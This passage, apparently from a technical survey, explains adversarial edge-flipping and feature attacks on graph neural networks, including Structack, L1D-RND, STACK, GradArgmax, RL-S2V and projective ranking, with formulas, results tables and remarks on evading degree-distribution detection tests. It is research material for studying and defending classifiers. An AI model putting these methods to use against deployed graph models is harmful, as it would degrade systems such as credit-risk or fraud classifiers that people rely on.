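An attacker with no surrogate model and no access to the victim model can still choose edges by a fixed rule, such as joining nodes that are far apart in the graph. This requires no training or gradients, but the attacker can't tell whether a particular edge flip does harm. The rule can only work if harmful edges share a property visible in the graph itself. They do in most of the usual test graphs, because linked nodes tend to belong to the same class.

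### Why links between classes do harm

Homophily is usually measured as the share h of edges that join two nodes of the same class. A GCN benefits from homophily because averaging a node's features with those of neighbours in its own class makes the class easier to recognise. An edge to a node of another class mixes in misleading features.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *What Does the Gradient Tell When Attacking the Graph Structure*, compare adding such an edge with weakening an existing one. Suppose a target of class 1 has n₁ neighbours of its own class and a smaller number n₂ of another class, and the model's confidence in class 1 is the share of neighbours that belong to it. The attacker can add an edge of small weight δ to a node of the other class, or take δ away from an edge to a node of class 1. The confidence then becomes

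$$p_{\text{add}}=\frac{n_1}{n_1+n_2+\delta},\qquad p_{\text{weaken}}=\frac{n_1-\delta}{n_1+n_2-\delta}$$

and the difference between the two is

$$p_{\text{add}}-p_{\text{weaken}}=\frac{\delta\,(n_2-n_1+\delta)}{(n_1+n_2)^2-\delta^2}$$

For a tiny δ this is negative whenever n₁ is larger than n₂, so adding an edge does more harm. A gradient measures the effect of such tiny changes, so gradient attacks mostly add edges between classes.

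The advantage of adding edges over deleting them usually holds for whole edges too. A target with three neighbours of its own class and one of another has a confidence of 0.75. Adding an edge to the other class lowers it to 0.6, while deleting an edge to its own class lowers it to about 0.67. If the target has two neighbours of its own class and one of the other, both changes give 0.5.

The argument doesn't apply to heterophilous graphs, where most of a node's neighbours belong to other classes and the model can't have learned to assign it its neighbours' most common class.

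However, most of the damage depends on which nodes of different classes the attacker joins, not just on whether their classes differ. In a graph with seven equally large classes, six out of seven random pairs would join different classes. Yet Liu and colleagues found that adding random edges equal to 5% of Cora's total lowered a retrained GCN's accuracy only from 81.7% to 81.2%. DICE, which uses the labels to join only nodes of different classes, lowered it to 80.9%, and the gradient attack GraD lowered it to 71.4%.

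Node features can help an attacker choose which edges to change. A GCN surrogate averages features over neighbours, which makes nodes look more alike and makes it harder to tell which pairs differ most. Liu and colleagues built a surrogate that also passes on the raw features. Attacks using it with GraD's loss lowered accuracy on Cora to 68.7%.

They also tried an attack loss with a penalty for reducing homophily. Without the penalty, Cora's h fell from 0.744 to 0.702. That drop is slightly larger than should be possible, since adding 5% more edges, all between classes, would lower h only to 0.709, so the count must differ somewhere. With the strictest penalty, h fell only to 0.727, and the GCN's accuracy still dropped to 72.9%. The attack kept about two thirds of its effect while causing only 40% as much loss of homophily.

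### Structack: joining remote nodes that have few edges

*Structack* (Hussain, Helic and colleagues, 2021) introduces a global poisoning attack that uses only the adjacency matrix, without features, labels, a model or queries. The attacker only adds edges, and has to guess from the graph's structure which ones will do harm.

It looks first for nodes with few edges. In a GCN without its non-linear step, the influence of node w's features on node u after K layers is

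$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{d_u d_w}}\sum_{\text{walks}}\ \prod_{i=1}^{K-1}\frac{1}{d_{v_i}}$$

where the sum covers every walk of K steps from u to w, and the vᵢ are the nodes in between. The factor in front shrinks as w's degree grows. If u has degree 3 after the attack, counting its self-link, a new neighbour of degree 2 gets a weight of 0.34 in a two-layer GCN, and a new neighbour of degree 100 gets 0.02. The argument depends on the GCN's particular weighting. In a network that takes a plain average, the new neighbour's own degree makes no difference to its direct weight.

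Structack then uses the distance between nodes in place of the missing class labels. Many networks consist of communities, which are densely connected groups of nodes, and members of a community often share a class. Two nodes that are far apart probably belong to different communities, and so perhaps to different classes.

Hussain and colleagues checked both ideas by adding 5% more edges to five graphs and training a GCN on the result. In one test they sorted the nodes into ten groups by degree and added random edges between each pair of groups. Edges between low-degree nodes did the most harm. In the other test they connected random nodes to nodes at increasing distances, and edges between more distant nodes did more harm.

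For a budget of k edges, the attack proceeds as follows:

1. Compute a centrality score for every node, which measures how important its position in the graph is.
2. Take the 2k nodes with the lowest scores, and split them into the k lowest and the k next lowest.
3. Compute how similar each node in one half is to each node in the other.
4. Pair the two halves so that the total similarity is as small as possible, and add an edge for each pair.

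The pairing step uses the Hungarian algorithm, a standard method that considers all the pairs together. Suppose nodes a and b need partners from c and d, and the distances are 6 for a–c, 5 for a–d, 5 for b–c and 2 for b–d. Taking the longest distance first would join a to c and leave b with d, for a total of 8. The Hungarian algorithm instead joins a to d and b to c, for a total of 10.

There are other centrality scores besides degree and other similarity measures besides distance. The table lists the measures Hussain and colleagues tried, with the time and memory they state for each. The graph has n nodes and m edges, and t is the number of rounds in a calculation that repeats until its result settles.

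| Measure | What it captures | Time | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degree | number of edges | m | m |
| Eigenvector centrality | links to nodes that themselves score highly | m | n + m |
| PageRank | how often a random walker visits the node | t·m | n + m |
| Betweenness | share of shortest paths that run through the node | n·m | n + m |
| Closeness | how near the node is to all others | n·m | n + m |
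| Katz similarity | number of paths between two nodes, with short ones counting most | t·m | n² |
| Community similarity | density of edges between the two nodes' communities | m | m |
| Distance | length of the shortest path | k·m | m |

The time for Katz similarity looks too low, because just filling a table of n² entries takes n² operations. On PubMed, computing Katz similarity took about 100 minutes, while the whole attack with degree and community similarity took less than two minutes.

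The number of steps needed to pair the nodes grows with k³. For a 5% budget on PubMed, k is 2,216 and k³ is about 11 billion, which is manageable. On OGB-arXiv, which has 1.17 million edges, k would be about 58,000 at the same budget. The pairing could then take about 18,000 times as many steps as on PubMed, and a table of similarities between the two halves would need about 14 gigabytes. Structack would also select 69% of all the nodes, so choosing those with the lowest scores would do little to narrow the selection. An attacker on a large graph would need a smaller budget or a simpler way to pair nodes.

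Pairing nodes at random is the simplest method, and it loses surprisingly little effectiveness. Hussain and colleagues tested 24 combinations of node choice and pairing, including random versions of both. Choosing nodes by degree or PageRank and then pairing them at random outperformed half of the other combinations. This makes sense if most random pairs already join nodes of different classes, because careful pairing can then add little.

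### Structack's results with a 5% budget

The seven best combinations did not differ significantly from each other. The table compares them with other attacks by the accuracy of a GCN trained on the changed graph. Metattack had access to the features and some of the labels, and PGD also had access to the model's weights.

| Attack | Citeseer | Cora | Cora-ML | PolBlogs | PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
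| None | 71.9 | 83.4 | 85.1 | 94.7 | 86.5 |
| Random additions | 72.6 | 80.6 | 82.2 | 83.6 | 85.9 |
| DICE | 70.6 | 80.1 | 80.7 | 82.4 | 83.3 |
| Metattack | 69.2 | 76.8 | 80.0 | 77.0 | did not finish |
| PGD | 63.8 | 75.2 | 80.2 | 83.3 | 82.6 |
| Structack, seven best | 71.3–71.9 | 78.4–79.0 | 80.1–80.5 | 75.3–78.9 | about 84.5 |

Structack did about as much damage as Metattack on Cora-ML and PolBlogs, and about three quarters as much on Cora. On PubMed it was weaker than DICE. On Citeseer it had almost no effect, while PGD lowered accuracy by eight points. Hussain and colleagues describe Structack as comparable with the strongest attacks on most datasets, which is fair for three of the five. Structack may have done well on PolBlogs because the blogs have no descriptive features. The GCN therefore depends entirely on the edges, and an attacker without access to features is at no disadvantage.

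On PolBlogs, the program must also have used some nodes more than once, a step that the description of the method leaves out. A 5% budget on that graph is 835 edges, which would need 1,670 different nodes, but the graph has only 1,222.

Structack's advantage in time and memory is much clearer. The next table gives both, and the largest share of edges that each attack could change before a statistical test detected the changes.

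| Attack | Cora: time, memory | Unnoticed up to | PubMed: time, memory | Unnoticed up to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DICE | 4 s, 1,623 MB | 5% | 3.1 min, 773 MB | 1% |
| Metattack | 7.7 min, 2,096 MB | 1% | over 3 weeks | – |
| PGD | 12.1 min, 2,232 MB | 7.5% | 26 h, 19,779 MB | 0.4% |
| Structack, degree and community | 3 s, 322 MB | 0.75% | 1.7 min, 901 MB | 0.3% |
| Structack, degree and distance | 6 s, 431 MB | 0.75% | 8.1 min, 1,995 MB | 0.3% |
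| Structack, degree and Katz | 1.3 min, 587 MB | 0.75% | 98 min, 13,918 MB | 0.3% |
| Structack, betweenness and Katz | 5.1 min, 626 MB | 1% | 6.3 h, 13,918 MB | 0.3% |

On Cora, Structack with degree and community similarity was about 150 times as fast as Metattack and 240 times as fast as PGD. The gap was wider on PubMed, but there Metattack and PGD did not fit on the 16-gigabyte graphics card and had to run on CPUs. Among the seven best combinations, the choice of measures greatly affects running time but hardly affects accuracy. The combination of betweenness and Katz similarity is slow, but it can change slightly more edges unnoticed on Cora and Cora-ML, so Hussain and colleagues expect attackers who want to hide to prefer it.

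### Why the changes are easy to detect

The test in the last table compares the original and changed graphs by their distributions of degrees and of local clustering coefficients, which measure how many of a node's neighbours have edges to each other. Hussain and colleagues count an attack as unnoticed if a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test finds no significant difference in either distribution.

At the 5% budget used for the accuracy figures, Structack fails this test on all five graphs. PGD passes it on every graph except PubMed, and even random additions go undetected up to 2.5% on Cora. Hussain and colleagues didn't report how much Structack reduces the victim's accuracy at budgets that would escape detection.

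The reason is Structack's preference for nodes with few edges. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test looks at the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, and for two samples of n nodes it reports a difference at the 5% level once the gap exceeds roughly

$$1.36\,\sqrt{2/n}$$

This is 0.039 for the 2,485 nodes of Cora, or about 96 nodes. Each edge that Structack adds raises two nodes from the lowest degree to the next, so 48 edges, or 0.95% of Cora's edges, should be enough to trigger the test. Hussain and colleagues tried only certain budgets, and Structack passed at 0.75% and failed at 1%. The same calculation for PubMed gives 135 edges, or 0.30%, and the highest budget at which Structack passed was 0.3%.

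The calculation doesn't depend on how the nodes are paired, so every version that chooses nodes by degree has the same limit. To stay hidden, an attacker would have to spread the new edges over nodes with different degrees, which would probably make the attack less damaging.

This test requires a defender to compare the graph against a clean copy. Hussain and colleagues acknowledge that this is impractical for a network that constantly gains and loses edges, where the degrees change even without an attack.

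### L1D-RND: joining the target to a hub

L1D-RND is the naive baseline that Ngo and colleagues added to their 2026 benchmark. It attacks one node at a time and needs no training. Its name combines the L¹ norm (the sum of the absolute values in a list of numbers), degree and randomness. The attacker sets a sample ratio r between 0 and 1, and repeats these steps until the budget runs out:

1. Draw a random number between 0 and 1. Add an edge if it is above 0.5, and remove one otherwise.
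2. To add an edge, take a random sample of the nodes that aren't neighbours of the target, with a share r of them in the sample. Join the target to the sampled node that has the highest degree.
3. To remove an edge, take a random sample of the target's original neighbours, leaving out any that the attack has added. Score each one by the L¹ norm of its own features and those of all its neighbours, and cut the edge to the one with the highest score.

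Suppose the target has four neighbours, eight other nodes are available, r is 0.5 and the budget is two flips. The first random number is 0.8, so the attack adds an edge. It samples four of the eight nodes, which have degrees 2, 9, 4 and 3, and connects the target to the node with degree 9. It may miss a node with degree 30 among the four it didn't sample. Ngo and colleagues sample the nodes so that the attack doesn't always use the biggest hub in the graph.

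The second random number is 0.3, so the attack removes an edge. It samples two of the four original neighbours, p and q. Each feature is 1 if the paper contains a particular word. Paper p has 12 words and its neighbours have 10 and 18, which gives a score of 40. Paper q has 20 words and its only neighbour, the target, has 10, which gives 30. The attack cuts the edge to p, which has the higher score.

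Paper p scores higher than q because it has more neighbours, although q has more words. When all papers have a similar number of words, the score is roughly proportional to degree. The score does not measure whether p resembles the target or shares its class, so the attack may well cut an edge that was already misleading the victim.

L1D-RND needs the graph's edges and, for removals, the features of nodes up to two steps from the target. It uses no labels, model or queries. A version that only adds edges could also work without the features.

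Structack looks for nodes with few edges and L1D-RND for nodes with many, which seems contradictory. Ngo and colleagues prefer hubs because a hub gathers information from many neighbours and passes it on to the target. In a two-layer GCN, the hub's own features indeed count for little, as the weight of 0.02 above shows. But the features of all the nodes around the hub reach the target too, and their total weight is

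$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{d_t}}\times\text{the average of }\frac{1}{\sqrt{d_k}}\text{ over the hub's neighbourhood}$$

where d_t is the target's degree and d_k that of each node k around the hub. This doesn't shrink as the hub grows. If the target has degree 3 and the nodes around the hub have degree 4, the total is 0.29, not far below the 0.34 for a single new neighbour of degree 2.

A hub therefore pulls the target towards the average of the hub's neighbourhood. In a homophilous graph, this does harm if the hub belongs to another class, which L1D-RND doesn't check. The benchmark's victim models also included networks that take a plain average or a maximum over neighbours, and these don't reduce a hub's weight.

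Structack's experiments don't rule out hubs as partners in a targeted attack either. In a global attack, the attacker chooses both ends of each edge, and an edge between two hubs is weak partly because hubs are hard to misclassify. In a targeted attack, one end is fixed, and only that node has to be misclassified. Joining it to a hub should also be harder to detect, since adding one edge to a node that has a hundred barely changes the degree distribution.

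Ngo and colleagues found that L1D-RND did better than purely random flips in 84% of settings, by about five percentage points on average. Against GRAND, a defence that trains on randomly altered copies of the graph, its lead over random flips was 13.4 points. Versions that only add or only remove edges also beat random flips, and the version that only adds was often better than the full attack, which uses about half its budget on removals. This agrees with the analysis of homophily, which favours additions.

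L1D-RND was the weakest attack in the benchmark against undefended models on homophilous graphs, but it did better than more elaborate attacks against several defended ones. Ngo and colleagues hypothesise that defences are designed around the kind of edges that gradient attacks choose, and that simpler changes don't fit this pattern. The ablation shows that the degree rule and the feature rule both help, but it doesn't test this explanation.

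### Random-walk importance instead of gradients

A rule can also come from a mathematical approximation to the gradient. In *Towards More Practical Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks* (2020), Ma, Ding and Mei considered an attacker who can change only a few nodes and can't touch the best-connected ones. For example, someone with a few fake accounts can't edit a celebrity's profile. Their experiments change node features, not edges, but they choose the nodes using only the graph.

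Let M be the table of probabilities for one step of a random walk, in which a walker at node i moves to each neighbour, or stays put, with probability 1/dᵢ. For a GCN with L layers that takes plain averages, Ma and colleagues show that changing node i's features raises the loss, on average and to a first approximation, in proportion to

$$I_i=\sum_{j}\,[M^{L}]_{ji}$$

This is the expected number of walkers at node i if one walker starts at every node and each takes L steps. The model's weights affect all nodes equally in this approximation, so the attacker can rank the nodes without knowing the weights. In a chain a–b–c with L = 1, the middle node scores 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/2 = 1.33 and each end scores 0.83, so the attacker would change b. The proof assumes that a node's chance of belonging to each class doesn't depend on where it is in the graph.

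Choosing the nodes with the highest scores raised the loss as predicted, but increased the number of misclassified nodes much less. The top-scoring nodes tend to influence the same targets, and misclassifying a target twice gains nothing. Suppose changing x would fool targets 1 to 4, changing y would fool 1 to 3, and changing z would fool 5 and 6. An attacker who picked two nodes by score alone would choose x and y and fool four targets, while x and z would fool six.

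Ma and colleagues therefore correct the scores after each choice. For every target, they list the 30 nodes most likely to influence it. In each round, they choose the node that appears on the most lists, delete the lists that include it, and exclude its immediate neighbours from later rounds.

In the main experiments, the attacker changed 1% of the nodes and could not choose any from the top 10% by degree. The table gives the accuracy of a two-layer GCN and a seven-layer JK-Net, which combines the outputs of all its layers.

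| Choice of nodes | Citeseer: GCN | JK-Net | Cora: GCN | JK-Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 75.1 | 72.9 | 85.6 | 86.2 |
| Random | 71.3 | 60.8 | 81.3 | 68.8 |
| Highest degree | 67.5 | 52.5 | 78.2 | 60.7 |
| Random-walk score | 69.9 | 60.8 | 79.5 | 71.2 |
| Corrected score | 65.1 | 46.6 | 78.5 | 52.7 |

Most of the improvement came from the correction. Without it, the random-walk score did worse than taking the nodes with the highest degree, and against JK-Net on Cora it did worse than choosing nodes at random. The corrected score was clearly best against the deeper network, where a change spreads further. Against the GCN on Cora, choosing nodes by degree did just as well.

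The correction also needs more computation. The plain score takes only L passes over the edges, because the attacker can add up the walkers without tracking where each one started. For the corrected score, the attacker must track which nodes influence which targets, and with the four-step walks in these experiments, those nodes can make up much of a small graph.

The attack as a whole also relied on the model. To decide which features to change and in which direction, Ma and colleagues averaged the victim model's gradients over all nodes and used the signs for the 2% of features that mattered most. They argue that a real attacker would know this from experience with the subject, such as which words suggest a topic. All the attacks in the table used the same feature changes, so the comparison between ways of choosing nodes is fair, but the accuracy figures depend on knowing which features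 to change and how.

### STACK: changing the graph's spectrum

Xu, Sun and colleagues propose an attack called STACK ("strict black-box graph attack") in *Blindfolded Attackers Still Threatening* (2022). It looks for the edge flips that would most change how a network combines information from neighbouring nodes, whatever the network is. Unlike Structack, it has no fixed preference for certain nodes.

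Many graph models combine neighbours by multiplying with a table of the form

$$S=D^{-\alpha}A\,D^{-1+\alpha}$$

where A includes a self-link for every node and D holds the degrees. Setting α to 1/2 gives the GCN's weighting, and setting it to 1 gives a plain average, which is also a step of a random walk. STACK tries to maximise

$$\big\|(S')^{k}-S^{k}\big\|_F$$

within the budget. S′ is the table for the changed graph, k is the number of steps over which information spreads, and the double bars with the subscript F mean the square root of the sum of squared entries. Xu and colleagues recommend a k of 1 or 2 against a GCN and a larger one to capture wider patterns.

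For example, if two nodes have no edge between them, each keeps its own features, so S has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Joining the nodes changes every entry to 1/2, because each node now receives the average of both nodes' features. The distance between the two tables is 1. It would still be 1 if the nodes had identical features, even though averaging would then change nothing. STACK doesn't distinguish these cases because it uses neither features nor labels.

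The best flips under this objective depend on α, which the attacker doesn't know. But the eigenvalues of S, numbers that describe how strongly S preserves different patterns across the graph, are the same for every α. Xu and colleagues therefore replace the objective with a lower bound that depends only on the eigenvalues.

This brings back a cost that simple rules avoid. Computing all the eigenvalues of a general table with n rows takes a number of operations proportional to n³, or about 15 billion for Cora's largest connected component, and scoring every possible flip exactly would mean repeating that millions of times. An attacker can save most of this work by computing the eigenvalues and eigenvectors once and estimating how each flip would shift them. If u is the eigenvector for the eigenvalue λ, scaled so that uᵀDu = 1, the standard first-order estimate for adding an edge between nodes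 i and j is

$$\Delta\lambda\approx 2u_iu_j-\lambda\,(u_i^2+u_j^2)$$

which takes only a few multiplications. The estimate gets worse as the flips accumulate. Xu and colleagues use approximations of this general kind, take account of how flips affect each other, and restart the approximation to keep the errors from building up.

They report that STACK lowered the macro-F1 score by 5.5% in node classification and by 29.5% in graph classification. Macro-F1 combines precision and recall and gives every class equal weight, so these figures aren't directly comparable with the accuracy losses from Structack. The larger effect on graph classification is plausible, since the eigenvalues describe the whole graph.

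Xu and colleagues give the example of a bank that uses a model to predict credit risk from a network of loans. Its customers can't query the model and know nothing about how it works. But they probably can't see the loan network either, and both STACK and Structack need all of it.

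## Projective ranking: a scorer trained on the victim's answers

A fixed rule such as Structack's needs no training, but it can't adapt to the mistakes of a particular victim. An attacker with access to the victim can train a small network to predict which new edges will mislead it, then use that network on many graphs. *Projective Ranking* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2021) proposed such an attack, and *Projective Ranking-based GNN Evasion Attacks* (2022) describes it at greater length. The attack scores every edge missing from a graph and adds the ones with the highest scores.

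The victim models in this section classify whole graphs, as GRABNEL's did. Each computes a vector for every node, much as a GCN does, and then pools the vectors into one, for instance by adding them up. A final layer predicts the class from the pooled vector. All attacks in this section are evasion attacks, and the budget k is the number of edges the attacker may change in each graph.

Zhang and colleagues tried to improve on two attacks from *Adversarial Attack on Graph Structured Data*, GradArgmax and RL-S2V. GradArgmax starts from scratch on each graph, and RL-S2V learns a strategy for a single budget.

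### GradArgmax: a new gradient for every edge

Like FGA, GradArgmax flips the pair of nodes with the largest gradient and then recomputes the gradients on the changed graph. But it differentiates through the victim instead of a surrogate.

GradArgmax, as defined in 2018, can both add and delete edges. *Adversarial Attack on Large Scale Graph* describes it as only able to delete them, which matches the 2018 tests on node classifiers but not the definition.

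The attack needs no preparation, but each of its k steps requires a forward and a backward pass through the victim and covers all pairs of nodes. The attack can't reuse any of this computation on the next graph.

A gradient can also miss a harmful edge. Suppose a hidden unit in the victim outputs max(0, a − 0.5), where a is the weight of a possible edge. The gradient is zero at a = 0, although adding the edge, which sets a to 1, would raise the output to 0.5. *Projective Ranking-based GNN Evasion Attacks* lists such zero gradients among GradArgmax's faults.

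*Adversarial Attack on Graph Structured Data* suggests that pooling also makes candidate edges hard to tell apart, because it passes similar gradients back to every node. The results fit this explanation. When the attacker could delete one edge near a target node on Cora, GradArgmax lowered a GCN's accuracy from 81.0% to 71.3%, and trying every deletion lowered it only to 70.7%. But against graph classifiers, GradArgmax did worse than RL-S2V and the genetic algorithm from the same paper in every test.

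### RL-S2V: a policy for a fixed number of edges

RL-S2V uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions lead to a reward. Each action changes one edge. The program makes m changes and receives a reward only after the last one, which is 1 if the victim misclassifies the graph and −1 if it doesn't. The attacker only needs to see the victim's predicted class.

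The program learns to estimate the final reward that each possible change will lead to if it makes all later choices as well as possible. Comparing all pairs of nodes would be slow, so RL-S2V chooses one end of the edge first and then the other:

$$Q_1(s,u)=\max_{v}Q_2(s,u,v),\qquad Q_2(s,u,v)=\max_{u'}Q_1(s',u')$$

Here s is the current graph, s′ is the graph after changing the edge between u and v, and u′ is the first node of the next edge. For the last change, Q₂ is the reward itself. Choosing an edge's two nodes one at a time takes about 100 evaluations in a graph of 50 nodes, instead of 1,225. Both functions are graph neural networks built on a method called structure2vec. According to *Graph Reinforcement Learning for Combinatorial Optimization* (2024), the design is a variant of an algorithm that Khalil and colleagues published in 2017.

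The original tests used 15,000 random graphs with one, two or three connected components (separate pieces), which the victim had to count. The attacker was not allowed to change the true count. On graphs of 40 to 50 nodes, a victim with four rounds of message passing had 97.5% accuracy. Random changes lowered this to 82.8%, GradArgmax to 70.5% and RL-S2V to 58.7%. A genetic algorithm lowered it further, to 53.7%, but it used the victim's confidence as well as the predicted class.

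The trained policy was then tested on 150 new graphs without querying the victim. For the same victim and graph size, it reduced accuracy from 98.7% to 58.0%. A learned attack can therefore work on graphs it hasn't seen, at least when they come from the same source. But it isn't reliable, since accuracy under RL-S2V stayed above 91% on graphs of 15 to 20 nodes with a five-round victim.

Because the reward comes at the end, the policy depends on the budget it was trained for. A policy trained to add three edges may start with one that does no harm by itself but prepares for the other two. That first edge is useless to an attacker who can add only one. A policy trained to add one edge has not learned to build on an earlier change. Zhang and colleagues therefore retrain RL-S2V whenever the budget changes.

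### How projective ranking scores an edge

The attacker first runs the victim on the clean graph and records the embedding hᵢ of each node, meaning the vector that the victim's last graph layer computes for it. A small neural network with two layers then takes the embeddings of two nodes and scores the edge between them:

$$m_{ij}=\mathrm{softmax}\big(\mathrm{MLP}([h_i,h_j])\big)$$

MLP stands for the small network, and the square brackets join the two embeddings end to end. The attacker adds every missing edge to the graph at once, each with its score as a fractional weight:

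$$a^{c}_{ij}=a_{ij}+(1-a_{ij})\,m_{ij}\qquad (i\neq j)$$

Existing edges keep a weight of 1, because Zhang and colleagues let the attacker only add edges. The victim then classifies this fractional graph, Gᶜ, and the attacker adjusts the small network's weights φ to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(\varphi)=-\sum_{G}\ \sum_{y\neq y_G}\log p\,(y\mid G^{c})$$

where y_G is the true class of graph G. With two classes, this is just the negative log-probability of the wrong class, so the loss falls as the victim loses confidence in the right one. The sum runs over all the training graphs, and one scorer has to serve them all.

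To turn the scores into an attack, the attacker converts the k highest-scoring edges into whole edges and drops the rest. Zhang and colleagues call this step projection, by analogy with projected gradient descent. They apply it with k = 1 after each round of training to measure how often the attack succeeds with a whole edge, and they stop training early.

In a four-node example graph, nodes a, b and c form a chain a–b–c and d has no edges, so four of the six possible edges are missing. The raw scores in the table are invented, and the softmax turns them into weights that sum to 1.

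| Missing edge | Raw score | Weight in training | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| b–d | 2.0 | 0.61 | add | add | add |
| a–d | 1.0 | 0.22 | – | add | add |
| a–c | 0.5 | 0.14 | – | – | add |
| c–d | −1.0 | 0.03 | – | – | – |

In training, the victim classifies the chain with all four fractional edges in place. If there are two classes and the victim gives the true one a probability of 0.7, the loss is −log 0.3 = 1.20. If an adjustment to the scorer then moves weight between edges and lowers that probability to 0.4, the loss drops to −log 0.6 = 0.51.

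To attack, the attacker sorts the list once and takes as many edges as the budget allows. GradArgmax would need three backward passes to choose three edges, and RL-S2V would need a separate policy for each of the three budgets.

Zhang and colleagues' formula doesn't specify which scores the softmax normalises together. The example assumes that it normalises the scores of all the missing edges in one graph. The fractional edges then add up to one whole edge, which suits training for k = 1.

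### Results with one ranking and three budgets

Zhang and colleagues attacked a GCN with three hidden layers on six datasets: one synthetic (BA-2Motifs), one of proteins (ENZYMES) and four of molecules. They trained the scorer for one changed edge (k = 1) and reused its ranking for two and three, but ran the other attacks separately for each budget. The table gives the victim's accuracy at all three budgets.

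| Dataset | Clean | Random | GradArgmax | RL-S2V | Projective ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA-2Motifs | 99.6 | 78.9 / 54.4 / 50.1 | 60.5 / 51.1 / 50.1 | 50.0 / 50.0 / 50.0 | 50.0 / 50.0 / 50.0 |
| ENZYMES | 69.2 | 64.8 / 56.3 / 51.2 | 64.8 / 61.5 / 58.1 | 58.5 / 56.0 / 55.4 | 52.5 / 44.8 / 42.9 |
| Mutagenicity | 85.3 | 80.8 / 75.6 / 70.8 | 68.1 / 54.5 / 45.5 | 71.9 / 69.5 / 63.8 | 67.6 / 59.1 / 53.6 |
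| PC-3 | 67.1 | 64.6 / 60.1 / 57.6 | 66.1 / 65.4 / 65.3 | 57.9 / 55.9 / 55.0 | 56.1 / 52.1 / 49.6 |
| NCI109 | 76.5 | 73.8 / 67.6 / 63.3 | 77.0 / 74.0 / 71.0 | 66.0 / 65.0 / 64.1 | 68.4 / 59.0 / 56.8 |
| NCI-H23H | 64.8 | 60.1 / 55.3 / 53.5 | 56.1 / 53.3 / 52.6 | 54.4 / 52.9 / 52.0 | 53.1 / 50.3 / 50.1 |

Projective ranking did best or tied for best in 15 of the 18 comparisons. Reusing the ranking doesn't seem to have hurt its performance much. The method's average lead over RL-S2V grew from 1.8 percentage points with one edge to 6.2 with three, even though RL-S2V trained a policy for each budget.

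Part of that growing lead comes from RL-S2V's weakness. On NCI109, RL-S2V lowered accuracy by less than two more points with a second and third edge, and with three edges it did worse than random additions. Zhang and colleagues suspect that its Q-learning works poorly on longer sequences of changes. They didn't run a policy trained for one edge at larger budgets, so the table doesn't show how much effectiveness RL-S2V loses when the budget changes.

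The seemingly perfect result on BA-2Motifs is hard to interpret. Half of these graphs contain a ring of five nodes, and half contain a "house", a square with a triangle on top. Adding one edge across a five-node ring turns it into a house. This changes the graph's true class, so a victim that then predicts "house" is correct. The component-counting tests in 2018 prevented such changes, but this attack is limited only by its budget. Three random edges also lowered accuracy to 50.1%, and random edges seldom fall inside the ring, so the victim may predict "house" for nearly any graph with extra edges. In either case, this dataset can't be used to judge which attack chooses edges well.

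The molecules raise a similar doubt. Adding a bond between two atoms makes a different molecule, which may not exist and whose true class nobody has measured. Accuracy is calculated against the original label, so any prediction that changes from that label counts as an error.

It is also unclear how well the scorer works on new graphs. In the 2021 paper's algorithm, the attacker trains the scorer on the same graphs it then attacks, so the results in the table may partly reflect fitting to those graphs, which would not help on new ones.

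### A low bar to clear

GradArgmax did worse than random additions on PC-3 and NCI109 at every budget, and with a budget of one edge on NCI109 it slightly raised the victim's accuracy. An attack with full access to the victim should do better, and PR-BCD did when Wang, Chang and colleagues (2022) ran both attacks on the same graph classifiers in *Revisiting Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks for Graph Classification*.

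On NCI1, a set of molecules similar to NCI109, Wang and colleagues attacked a GCN that classified 79.0% of the clean graphs correctly. With a budget of 10% of each graph's edges, rounded up, or about four flips for an average molecule, GradArgmax lowered accuracy to 68.1% and PR-BCD lowered it to 31.1%. PR-BCD's figure is well below projective ranking's 56.8% on NCI109 with three edges, but the two experiments aren't directly comparable because Wang and colleagues' victim had five layers and their attacks could also delete edges.

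Wang and colleagues' own strongest attack, CAMA-subgraph, resembles projective ranking but learns separate weights for each graph instead of one scorer for all of them. It estimates how much each node contributed to the victim's prediction and keeps the top half. Then it gives each pair of these nodes a weight, improves the weights over up to 30 rounds of gradient descent on the victim, and flips the pairs with the largest weights. On NCI1 it lowered the GCN's accuracy to 17.5%.

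No published comparison establishes how projective ranking would perform relative to these attacks. Wang and colleagues list it among their baselines, but their tables contain no results for it. *Robust Graph Learning Against Adversarial Evasion Attacks via Prior-Free Diffusion-Based Structure Purification* (2025), which presents a defence, tests graph classifiers with GradArgmax, PR-BCD and CAMA-subgraph, but not projective ranking.

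### Edges that work badly together

An attacker who picks the k highest-scoring edges assumes that each edge does the same harm whichever others are added. In the four-node example, the two highest-scoring edges, b–d and a–d, both connect the isolated node d to the chain, so once the attacker adds one, the other may do little further harm.

Suppose the victim's classification margin on the clean graph is 1.0. Adding only b–d lowers it to 0.4, only a–d to 0.5, and only a–c to 0.7, so a ranking that is correct for single edges puts them in that order. But b–d and a–d together might leave a margin of 0.3, while b–d and a–c together bring it to −0.1. With a budget of two, projective ranking adds b–d and a–d and fails. An attack that rescored the remaining edges after adding b–d would pick a–c and succeed. Ma and colleagues met the same problem when they ranked nodes by random-walk score, and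 most of their attack's improvement came from correcting for it.

The scorer is trained on all the edges together, but each has only a small fractional weight. A molecule with 30 atoms and 30 bonds has 405 missing edges. If their weights sum to 1, the average weight is about 0.0025, and the combined effect of two such edges is far too small for the scorer to learn how two whole edges would interact.

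The results on Mutagenicity fit this account. With one edge, accuracy was almost the same under projective ranking (67.6%) and GradArgmax (68.1%). The next two edges lowered accuracy by another 22.6 points under GradArgmax, which recomputes its gradients after each edge, and by 14.0 points under projective ranking. On the other five datasets, GradArgmax never did better than projective ranking, so rescoring the edges helps little if the scores are poor to begin with. An attacker using projective ranking could also recompute the embeddings after each new edge and apply the same scorer again, which would take one extra run of the victim per edge and no new training.

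The scorer also can't distinguish between edges whose endpoints have the same embeddings, because those embeddings are its only input. In a ring of six identical atoms, all six have the same neighbourhood and therefore the same embedding, so the scorer gives every missing edge the same score. But an edge between opposite atoms makes two squares, while an edge between atoms two steps apart makes a triangle and a pentagon. GradArgmax's first gradient has the same limitation, because it depends only on what the victim computes at the two ends of an edge, which is identical for every pair in the ring. An attacker could tell the edges apart by running the victim on each changed graph. Real molecules are rarely this symmetrical as a whole, but they commonly contain rings and repeated groups of atoms.

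### The argument from mutual information

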